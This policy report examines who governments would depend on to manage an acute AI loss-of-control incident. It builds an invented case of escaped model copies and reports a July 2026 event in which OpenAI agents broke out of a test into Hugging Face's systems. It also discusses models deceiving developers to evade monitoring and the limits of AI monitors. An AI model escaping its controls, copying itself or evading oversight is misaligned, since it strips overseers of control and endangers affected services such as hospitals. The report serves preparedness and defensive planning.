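# Who governments would rely on to run an acute AI incident response

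## What running an AI emergency response involves

An acute AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious public harm and people have to make decisions within hours or days. Governments have long experience of emergencies in public health, computing, finance and heavy industry, and officials in all these fields rely on specialists from outside government. They probably depend on outsiders even more for AI, because most of the people who understand a particular system work for the frontier developer that built it (one of the few companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models). Because the best-informed people may also have the most to lose, a government has to take their interests into account when it works out who will decide, who will advise and who will do the technical work.

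Most AI incidents are less urgent than this. Investigators can study a faulty hiring tool for months, but they have only a weekend for an acute incident. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 records that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added between February and April 2026, some of them about older events. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging incidents may become a lasting feature of an economy full of AI agents (systems that take actions on their own).

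### An invented case

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds, at 9 p.m. on a Friday, copies of the company's newest model running on three other companies' servers. Nobody at the developer started them, and the usual stop command doesn't work on them. One of the three companies runs scheduling software for hospitals.

Someone has to decide whether the alert is real and whom to notify. That takes the developer's monitoring alerts and activity logs, plus the intrusion records of the three victims, and neither side can read the other's. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous agents and said the company did not know which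 model powered them. Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For several days, Hugging Face knew about the damage and OpenAI had evidence of the cause, but nobody had linked the two. Knowledge was uneven even within OpenAI. One team had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much that mattered.

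By ten o'clock the developer has to decide whether to call the government, and the official who answers has to decide whether this is an emergency. Both need to know how far the copies have spread and what they can do, and the developer holds nearly all of that information. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear line at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. Its fourth level includes widespread incidents in deployed systems, signs of strategic concealment and measurable harm; at the fifth, corrective measures no longer work. An official would need records from across the developer's customer base to place Friday's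 event on that scale.

A phone call also informs the government without giving it any means to act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the developers' industry body, separates reporting (a one-way notice to an authority after the event) from response (containing the problem as it unfolds). It warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace an ability to respond. The industry would benefit from lighter reporting duties, but the warning still seems right.

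The next step is diagnosis, and the most important fact for containment is where the copies are running. The developer can stop copies that run on its own machines, even if they reach out to other servers, but it can't stop them if someone, or the model itself, has copied the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) onto outside hardware. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls this full escape and treats it as still hypothetical, whereas AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other people's computers.

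*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to find the cause of an incident: activity logs (including the model's written reasoning), documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The developer holds most of this, along with the customer accounts that would show whether a user gave the orders. Outsiders can still learn a lot from the victim's records. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, though its team had to switch to an openly downloadable model because commercial models' safety filters blocked the work. The reconstruction showed what the attacker had done, but not whose model it was.

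Containment means deciding what to switch off and how much disruption to accept. The developer can halt its own runs, revoke access keys and suspend accounts, while the three victims and their cloud providers control the affected servers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat for good. He argues that responders who relax containment before neutralising the threat will have to start again, since a hostile system might leave dormant copies behind. His measures against such a system escalate from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, through shutting down networks and denying it computing power, to cutting electricity. An engineer can judge whether to cancel an access key, but deciding whether to cut a region's network while hospitals depend on it requires the knowledge of people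 who work for health services and network companies.

Someone must also decide what to tell reporters and the public before the facts are complete. The developer knows most of the facts but has reasons to withhold some of them. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. It is very hard for outsiders, including officials with no independent view of the logs, to tell whether a company does not yet know the answer or is unwilling to give it.

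During recovery, someone has to decide when the model may run again. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note that recovery from cyber incidents once took a day or two and now often takes weeks or months. The developer's engineers are the natural people to test whether the fix works, but their employer loses revenue every day the model stays off.

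### What officials count as an AI incident

How an official labels Friday's event affects who is called next, and some of the available labels fit it better than others. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two working categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026). Cihon spoke for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of NIST.

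Their first category covers attacks on AI systems, meaning anything that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or the information on it. This includes model theft, poisoned training data and malicious inputs, but not what a thief later does with a stolen model. As Nelson (2026) pointed out at the same workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, it also does not include every case in which AI merely helps an attacker deceive people.

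The second category covers harm from misuse or malfunction, from a user getting help with a bioweapon to an operational failure in critical infrastructure. The copies on the three companies' servers would fall here. But while the attack definition includes imminent danger, the wording for misuse and malfunction covers only cases where AI "caused harm". Read literally, it would not apply at nine on Friday if the copies had broken nothing yet. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. These are working definitions on slides, so one shouldn't read too much into the wording, but the gap matters in an emergency because a response is most useful in the hours before the harm.

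RAND's study, by Somani and colleagues, defines loss of control by the system's behaviour, as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The invented case fits this definition well. The definition excludes a thief running stolen weights and a customer using a model for a cyberattack, because a human is directing the system in both cases.

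Researchers also disagree about how bad things must get before an incident counts as loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident probably falls short of that, yet observers told Booth it was the first real-world loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sort events into three grades. A "deviation" causes less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event, "bounded" loss of control can do great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. These grades are more useful to a government than a single definition, because the boundary between the first two is roughly where an incident stops being a company's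 own problem.

The closest official match to the invented case is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, NSA and CISA. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and NIST's AI centre appears in the document under a new name, CAISSI.) The document defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls placed on them. An incident can meet this definition without an attacker or any harm. The ninth of the document's ten practices is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents.

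### Deciding, advising and operating

A response involves a decider with the legal authority to choose what to do, an adviser who informs the choice, and an operator who carries it out on the system. Relying on the company means something different for each role.

At the start of an incident, the developer decides how to respond by default, because it owns the model and its managers can act before any official has heard of the problem. This leaves a private firm weighing public safety against its own losses. Which officials could take over the decision, and under what law, depends on government plans.

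When the developer acts as adviser, an official makes the decision but relies on the company's account of the event. An incomplete account is a greater danger than an outright lie. An engineer may sincerely think the copies are harmless, or a lawyer may hold back a log until someone has reviewed it. A second opinion helps only if the person giving it can see the same evidence as the developer.

Using the developer as operator requires the least trust, because officials can often check the result, for example by testing whether access keys still work. A claim like "we have deleted every copy" is harder to check, because an outsider would need records from many other companies.

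In the first hours, one person, such as the developer's head of security, may fill all three roles. Recusing someone with a conflict of interest makes sense if they are a decider, and sometimes if they are an adviser, but it makes little sense if they are the only engineer who knows how to shut the system down.

### How the type of incident changes the answer

If criminals or a foreign state have stolen the weights, the developer loses its strongest means of control because it cannot revoke access to a file on someone else's hardware. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that such a theft may significantly undermine a government's ability to respond. The developer remains a valuable adviser on what the model can do and where it is weak, but intelligence agencies, police and cloud providers take over finding and stopping the thief.

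When a customer misuses a model, the developer has the account, the payment details and the prompts, and can cut off access in minutes. But it can only see activity on its own servers. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state running cyber operations through many accounts at one provider. If the same state also has accounts with a rival developer, that rival holds part of the evidence, and an intelligence agency may be the only body that knows who is behind the accounts.

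The developer's knowledge is most valuable when an agent malfunctions, but even then it has limits. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The business that deployed the agent also matters, because the fault may lie in the tools or instructions it supplied. Gruetzemacher would handle accidental failures with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that companies and regulators install in advance, and would reserve escalating measures under national-security authority for systems that actively resist. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those figures predate today's agents and are weak evidence of how often an acute incident would be accidental.

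No company can recall an openly downloadable model, and its developer cannot see who is running it or switch it off. Somani and colleagues point out that users can also modify such models with little oversight. Containment therefore depends on hosting platforms, cloud providers and the defenders of whatever the model is attacking. But anyone can study the weights, so academics, government scientists and rival companies may know the model nearly as well as its maker. Officials then have less reason to rely on the maker despite its conflict of interest.

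Responders may not know in the first hours which type of incident they face. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, its staff could not say whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly downloadable one. A government whose only plan was to call the model's developer would not have known which developer to call.

### Competence, conflict of interest and the candidates

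Responding to an acute AI incident takes several kinds of expertise that one person rarely has. The developer has almost all the knowledge about the particular model involved, including how it was trained, what it did in testing and where its copies run. General knowledge of AI is more widespread, but far more of the experts work outside government than in it. Emergency management is a separate skill that includes setting priorities with bad information, coordinating agencies and knowing what a hospital can do without. Experience in one of these areas can mislead people in another. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) tells corporate clients that a strong cyber response team is an important foundation for handling AI incidents, but that relying on it too much may backfire.

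A conflict of interest exists when someone's money, career, legal liability or loyalty could pull their judgement away from the public interest. An engineer with shares in the developer has a financial conflict. A government scientist who hopes to work there next year has a career conflict, which is harder to spot. Legal liability can influence a company through its lawyers. The same Mayer Brown slides advise companies to meet their legal duties while keeping the largest sources of legal risk in view. This is ordinary advice, but it means a company also has its own legal risk to consider when it decides what to tell officials. People may also be loyal to colleagues, or to an agency that wants to avoid blame. A conflict of interest doesn't show that a person's advice is wrong, but it gives officials a reason to check it.

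Many of the candidates were at the May workshop, where NIST had speakers from Google, Amazon's cloud business, the security firm CrowdStrike, universities and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The groups a government could call on are these:

- The developer's own staff know the model, hold the logs and can act within minutes. Their employer also faces the lawsuits.
- Rival developers' staff understand similar models and the ways they fail. They might gain from a competitor's shutdown, or play down the danger for fear that the next order will cover their own product.
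- Government technical institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), answer to the public. What they know about a given model depends heavily on the access its developer has allowed.
- Security and intelligence agencies can trace hostile states and are used to working through the night. Their habits of secrecy fit badly with telling the public what is going on.
- Contractors, including security firms and cloud companies' incident teams, bring practised responders at short notice. The developers are also their customers.
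- Academics have broad knowledge and, in many cases, no stake in the company. They usually have no logs and no experience of running an emergency, and some depend on developers for funding or computing power.
- Independent evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) brought in two of them, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and said they would publish the terms of their engagement. OpenAI had picked them itself, and a government might want to make that choice.

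## Who official plans put in charge

Governments have written much more about who should be told of an AI incident than about who would run the response. In the United States, none of the published federal AI plans gives an official clear power to order a frontier developer to switch off a model. Britain would use the general emergency arrangements it developed for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. The European Union has explicit written powers over developers, but they are suited to regulatory action that can take weeks. China has added AI security to a national emergency plan under which responsibility passes up from county governments to the central government. Under nearly all of these arrangements, the developer would do most of the technical work on its own model, often because no one else has been assigned to do it.

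### The US AI Action Plan and what followed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations from July 2025, briefly covers incident response. It recommends adding AI to the procedures that agencies already use for computer security incidents, to limit damage to critical services and infrastructure when AI systems fail.

Under the plan, NIST and CAISI would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and equipment for incident response teams, such as "fly-away kits" (portable gear that responders carry to a victim's site). CISA would revise the playbooks that federal civilian agencies follow after a cyber incident, so that each agency's chief information security officer consults its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office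 would encourage information sharing about AI vulnerabilities. The plan also proposes a new AI information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure, led by Homeland Security.

These are jobs for the months before an emergency. Neither NIST nor CAISI has the power to regulate companies. The playbooks apply to federal agencies, so they would help a department whose own AI system had failed. They give nobody authority over a developer whose model is running out of control on other people's servers. Of the advisers the plan names, CAISI is the most likely to know something about how frontier models work internally, since a chief AI officer mostly knows the agency's own systems.

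This preparation deliberately includes industry. Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike, which all spoke at NIST's May workshop, have staff who would be on call in a real incident. The companies have plenty of practice, but the definitions discussed there could affect what they or their customers must report. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished formal reports from the everyday exchange of safety information between companies, researchers and governments. No federal official took on the job of building a channel for formal reports until October. Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, warned the May workshop that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

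In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and deciding which of them count as "covered frontier models", according to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee. Developers can volunteer to give the government limited access to their models before release, for security purposes, but the order creates no licensing scheme. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the order gave CAISI no role, and a spokesperson for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, declined to explain why.

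Early access matters in an emergency because officials who have already tested a model know something about it when the developer calls. But if those officials work in a classified programme, CAISI may not have their knowledge, even though the Action Plan gave CAISI and NIST central roles in preparing for incidents. One expert told Axios that developers have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also an economic incentive to promote what the models can do, which strengthens the case for the government being able to evaluate them itself. The same reasoning applies during an incident, though the incentive could reverse, because a company facing a shutdown order would want its model to look harmless.

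### The October 2026 practices for developers

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that are the most specific federal text on what happens when an AI agent escapes its controls. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and the organisation running the agent does the work at every stage.

A developer that followed them would have a written control policy, with planned responses to defined scenarios and software to enforce them automatically. It could block or terminate an agent quickly, and it would run drills and keep a channel open for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would have been useful to Hugging Face in July, though a victim still has to guess which company's channel to use.

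The agencies leave each company to set its own criteria for incident severity. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so there is still no common threshold at which a company's problem becomes the government's. They do recognise near-misses, meaning events that came close to an incident or posed a foreseeable risk of one. This partly closes the gap in the May definitions, which covered misuse and malfunction only after harm had occurred.

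Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in pausing or restarting a project, once they know the risks. An executive can stop a project that an engineer can't, and it is easier to hold a named executive responsible afterwards. Executives also answer to investors for the lost revenue, though, so involving them makes the decision more accountable but not more independent.

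For advice, the agencies recommend independent external auditors and evaluators, and they let the company choose them. Johnson describes critics who think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small circle of non-profits and private research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, and who want to know why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The critics have a point about emergencies, because a response firm has forensic staff who are used to being on call and a research group may not. But tracing an intruder through a network takes different expertise from explaining why a model behaved as it did, and an official would want both kinds of advice.

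It is also unclear how much the operators themselves would know. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. If a company ignores that advice, an official who calls during an incident may find that nobody there has read the relevant logs.

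NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. This distinction could affect which part of government responds. An event can be both, as in July, but their examples of control incidents also include an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions or moves physical machinery in ways nobody approved. The US government has a long-standing structure for coordinating the response to a major cyberattack. It is much less clear who would lead if an agent emptied accounts using passwords it legitimately held.

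### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force that might eventually settle who would be in charge. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI and to consult companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...*, 2026).

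*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists the group's members. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its advisers from outside government are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March.

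These people are well placed to make decisions because, between them, they can reach the president in minutes, direct the military and open an investigation into a company. They are less suited to advising on a technical emergency, since none of the four leaders made a career in AI research. Some know the industry as investors. Kupor, for instance, was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI companies. That experience helps them understand how the companies work, but the government would want to check for continuing financial interests before relying on anyone with such a background in a decision about a particular developer.

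The charter instructs the group to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while avoiding overregulation and regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of the body that oversees it). Riley says the group's recommendations will cover how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Those powers have gaps. CISA can issue emergency directives only to federal civilian agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for unfair practices, but that takes months or years. The intelligence director coordinates spy agencies but has no general authority to give orders to private firms. A president can also invoke emergency economic and communications statutes, but Congress wrote them with wars and foreign threats in mind, and it is unclear how far they would apply to a domestic company's model.

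The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". So at the start of December the federal government was still working out how it would respond, after models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer.

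Michael has the task closest to incident response. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he will build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Yet the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and the accord that AI chief executives signed in September is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Companies may still heed the warning because they want government contracts and goodwill. But if a company's lawyers advised silence on the first night of an incident, it would have to weigh the political risk of staying silent against the legal risk of reporting, and officials can't be sure what it would decide.

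The group doesn't include CISA, which works with the hospitals, utilities and other organisations that an AI incident would be likely to disrupt. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out its absence the day after the announcement. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who warned that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. In the invented case, somebody has to find out within an hour which hospitals use the affected scheduling software and whether they can manage on paper. CISA is the natural agency to ask. It co-wrote the October practices, so the administration hasn't excluded it from AI work altogether, and Clayton could presumably bring it in when he needed it. But people who first meet during an emergency tend to lose time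 working out who does what.

On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also run the office of the national cyber director until the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies. He would then oversee the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the White House's cyber policy. This would give a developer an obvious person to call and remove some handovers between agencies, but all three jobs would be busiest at the same time during an acute incident. An intelligence chief also has professional reasons to withhold information that hospitals and the public need.

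### State laws and the limits of a report

Two American states have gone further than the federal government in requiring companies to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's duties are due to start in January 2027.

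The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Friday's copies have hurt nobody, so the developer's lawyers would have to decide whether the model had deceived the company and whether the danger had materially increased. That might reasonably take them more than a weekend.

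A deadline that runs from the company's own discovery can also come late, as the July incident showed. OpenAI did not connect its alert to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline running from then would have expired on 23 July, a week after the victim disclosed it publicly.

The reports the authority receives may also contain little detail. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. That is enough to open a file, but a responder would need to know where the copies are running, which credentials they hold and who can revoke them, and would need updates as the situation changed. California's emergency office has long experience of wildfires and earthquakes, and it can pass a report on to the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the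 developer's systems or order a shutdown. The Department of Financial Services knows how to deal with reluctant companies because it has supervised banks and insurers for years, including their cybersecurity, but that experience would help most in an inquiry after the event.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) shows what it would take to connect the two. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that it could coordinate emergency containment. The agency would have legal powers to gather the information it needs for an investigation and to demand stronger security from other AI providers as well. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" for it, and anything that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. Friday's copies would almost certainly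 qualify, since few such cases would hold up once the model was found running on strangers' servers. The scheme would still need an agency whose staff could carry out the containment.

Before these laws, companies had voluntarily promised little. The Future of Life Institute's review of company commitments, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no published Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents. The company had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second internal safety level. Such a notice would be useful for alerting officials to a powerful model, but it would not inform them of an emergency in progress.

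### Britain

Britain has no published plan specifically for AI emergencies on the scale of its pandemic plans, so its general arrangements would apply. Under the first of these, the lead-department rule, the department normally responsible for a subject leads the response when something goes wrong in it. For AI that would probably be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the rule works best when an emergency stays within one subject. If escaped copies of an AI system disrupted hospitals, the health department would lead on the consequences for patients, and if a criminal had released the copies, the Home Office would have a strong claim to lead.

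When an emergency is too big for one department, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister chairs it in the most serious cases, and experts attend as needed. COBR has no legal powers, but it brings together the people who do, so that the minister who could cut off a network hears from the minister whose hospitals depend on it. When an emergency needs scientific advice, ministers can also draw on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members vary with the crisis.

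The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has a clearly defined role. In a national cyber emergency, the most serious of the six categories the authorities use to grade cyberattacks, ministers provide strategic leadership through COBR while the NCSC coordinates the response across government and with the police. AISI has no equally clear published role. It is part of the science department, and the government set it up to research and test advanced models but did not make it a regulator. Its researchers would be obvious people to ask what an escaped model can do, particularly if they had tested it before release. But that access depended on the developers' agreement, and the institute's founding role gives it no power to demand logs during an incident.

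COBR would probably hear from two technical bodies, one with expertise in cyber response and the other in frontier models. This could work well, provided someone has decided beforehand which body speaks for the technical side when they disagree. The two bodies' public guidance has mostly dealt with prevention. In May 2026, the NCSC, CISA (2026) and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice on adopting AI agents carefully. The advice is for organisations that use agents and does not assign anyone command of an emergency.

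Ministers do have strong reserve powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may be too weak or too slow, the government can make temporary regulations with much of the force of an act of Parliament. The regulations must be proportionate and lapse within 30 days. The government could use these powers over a data centre in Britain, but they are much less useful against a model that an American company runs on servers in Texas. Most of the leading developers are American, so in many kinds of incident the British government would depend on the developer's cooperation and on whoever was in charge in Washington.

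### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, explicit power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026.

The makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Office can then demand documents, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated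 concern about risk across the EU, the office can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, the AI Office is in a much stronger position than any American agency, but its procedure suits a regulator building a case. It has to consult a board of the member states before evaluating a model, and it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requiring measures. Withdrawing a model from the market ends its sale but doesn't stop copies already running on other people's machines. National governments remain responsible for police, hospitals, power grids and national security. In practice, the AI Office would probably advise those governments in the first days and make decisions only once the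 question was whether the model could return to the market.

It is also unclear whether the office could step in on incidents like the one in July, which began in an internal test. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The office could argue that it has jurisdiction anyway, because the Commission takes a broad view of when a developer's duties begin and the code covers a model's whole life. But a company could dispute that, which could delay the response on the first night of an emergency.

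The act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the Commission chooses for their current scientific or technical knowledge. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must each publish a declaration of interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons, and the Commission can then use its powers of investigation. Few other official arrangements name outside AI experts as advisers and set conflict-of-interest rules for them in advance.

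The drawback is that the panel excludes everyone currently on a developer's payroll, which means nearly everyone with up-to-date knowledge of a particular frontier model. An academic may know a good deal about how models of a certain type tend to fail, but she won't know that this one behaved oddly in a test three weeks ago unless somebody shows her the records. The panel cannot demand those records itself. It has to make a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the company. This process suits a slow-building worry about a model's capabilities quite well, but an acute incident rather badly. Panel members are also outside experts with other jobs, so the EU would need a way to reach them at the weekend.

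### China and Japan

China's leadership revised the national emergency response plan in February 2025 and included AI security among the risks it covers. This puts AI in the same system as earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics, which the American and British governments had not done so explicitly. The system divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery. It grades emergencies as general, relatively large, major or especially major, with matching warning colours from blue to red.

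An emergency's grade helps determine who is in charge. County and city governments handle the lower grades, provinces handle the higher ones, and the central authorities step in when an emergency exceeds what a province can manage. Communist Party committees lead at each level of government. This makes it clearer who decides than anything in the American documents does, but it fits AI awkwardly. Unlike a flood, Friday's copies have no single location. They are running on servers belonging to three companies, possibly in three provinces, and could be somewhere else by morning. Officials can measure a river to grade a flood, but they would struggle to grade an AI incident in the first hours without the developer's help. If the first grade is too low, the response starts with a local government that is unlikely to have any frontier AI specialists.

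The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is the agency most likely to lead the technical side. It issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require providers to stop illegal output, fix the model and report to the authorities. Its rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines in the world. For all but the lowest grade of incident, operators of critical information infrastructure must report within an hour and most other network operators within four. These rules would clearly cover an escaped model that broke into computers, but might not cover one that did damage in some other way.

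There is little doubt about the state's authority over Chinese companies, so whoever is in charge could expect quick obedience to an order to shut down a model, but knowing which order to give is harder. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews what four of China's regulatory instruments and its AI companies' voluntary initiatives contribute to emergency preparedness, and suggests ways to extend existing rules and drafts. It draws partly on other countries' regulations and on voluntary industry standards. Those standards are largely the developers' own safety policies, so even a government with far more control over its companies might borrow from the industry when deciding what should trigger a response.

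Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its incident response framework on the premise that incidents are inevitable, and evaluates AI systems by whether people can observe what they are doing and contain them. The institute warns that an organisation that can't see why its system is misbehaving may not grasp how far the problem extends, and may suspend far more than it needs to. Officials with all the legal power they need therefore still have good reason to care about technical expertise, because a shutdown ordered with poor information will probably be very broad. The framework is for policymakers and for organisations that deploy AI, including their executives and security teams. A summary from Japan AISI explains that it is not a list of best practices, and it does not set up a chain of command for a national emergency.

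### Formal authority and available people

Official texts can settle questions of formal authority, such as whether an AI Office official may demand source code or whether a Californian emergency manager may order a shutdown. These powers are worth knowing before an incident, because a company's lawyers will know them. But the texts are poor evidence of whether the official demanding the code has staff who can read it.

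CAISI's recent history shows how much an agency's formal role can differ from its practical ability to respond. In July 2025 the Action Plan gave it a leading part in preparing for AI incidents. In June 2026 the president's order on frontier models gave it no role. By October it had a new name and was helping to write the government's guidance on runaway agents. Its formal standing changed each time, but none of these documents show how many of its small staff could go to a developer's office on a Friday night, or whether any of them had worked with the model in question.

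## Where the experts work and how fast governments can bring them in

CAISI had slightly more than 20 employees in November 2025. Staffing one desk day and night takes four or five people working normal hours, so CAISI could have covered only about five desks even if everyone there had dropped their other work. An incident like Friday's would probably need more people than that, and many of them would have to come from outside government.

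The headcount comes from *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by LawAI, a legal research organisation. Surge capacity means the people a government can bring in for a short time when an emergency is more than its own staff can handle. The researchers interviewed current and former US officials who work on AI policy and national security, consulted experts outside government, and searched public information. They describe their map of outside talent as a best guess because companies don't like to reveal who works on what, the field changes from quarter to quarter, and interviewees said that even the government has no complete database of its cleared AI security specialists.

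The interviewees may also have had reasons to stress the shortage, since officials want bigger budgets and outside experts may want the work. But the study covers only US citizens, because non-citizens generally can't get a security clearance, so it leaves out many experts, nearly all of whom work outside government. Either way, it is hard to dispute the main finding that the overwhelming majority of the relevant expertise is outside the federal government.

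LawAI sorts the experts into eight categories. It says more about their skills than about their employers, but its examples show roughly where each kind of specialist works.

| Expertise | Work in an incident | Typical employers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Explain the model's behaviour and find ways to control it | Frontier developers, non-profits such as Redwood Research |
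| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Establish what the model can do and trace harmful outputs to their source | Frontier developers, METR, CAISI |
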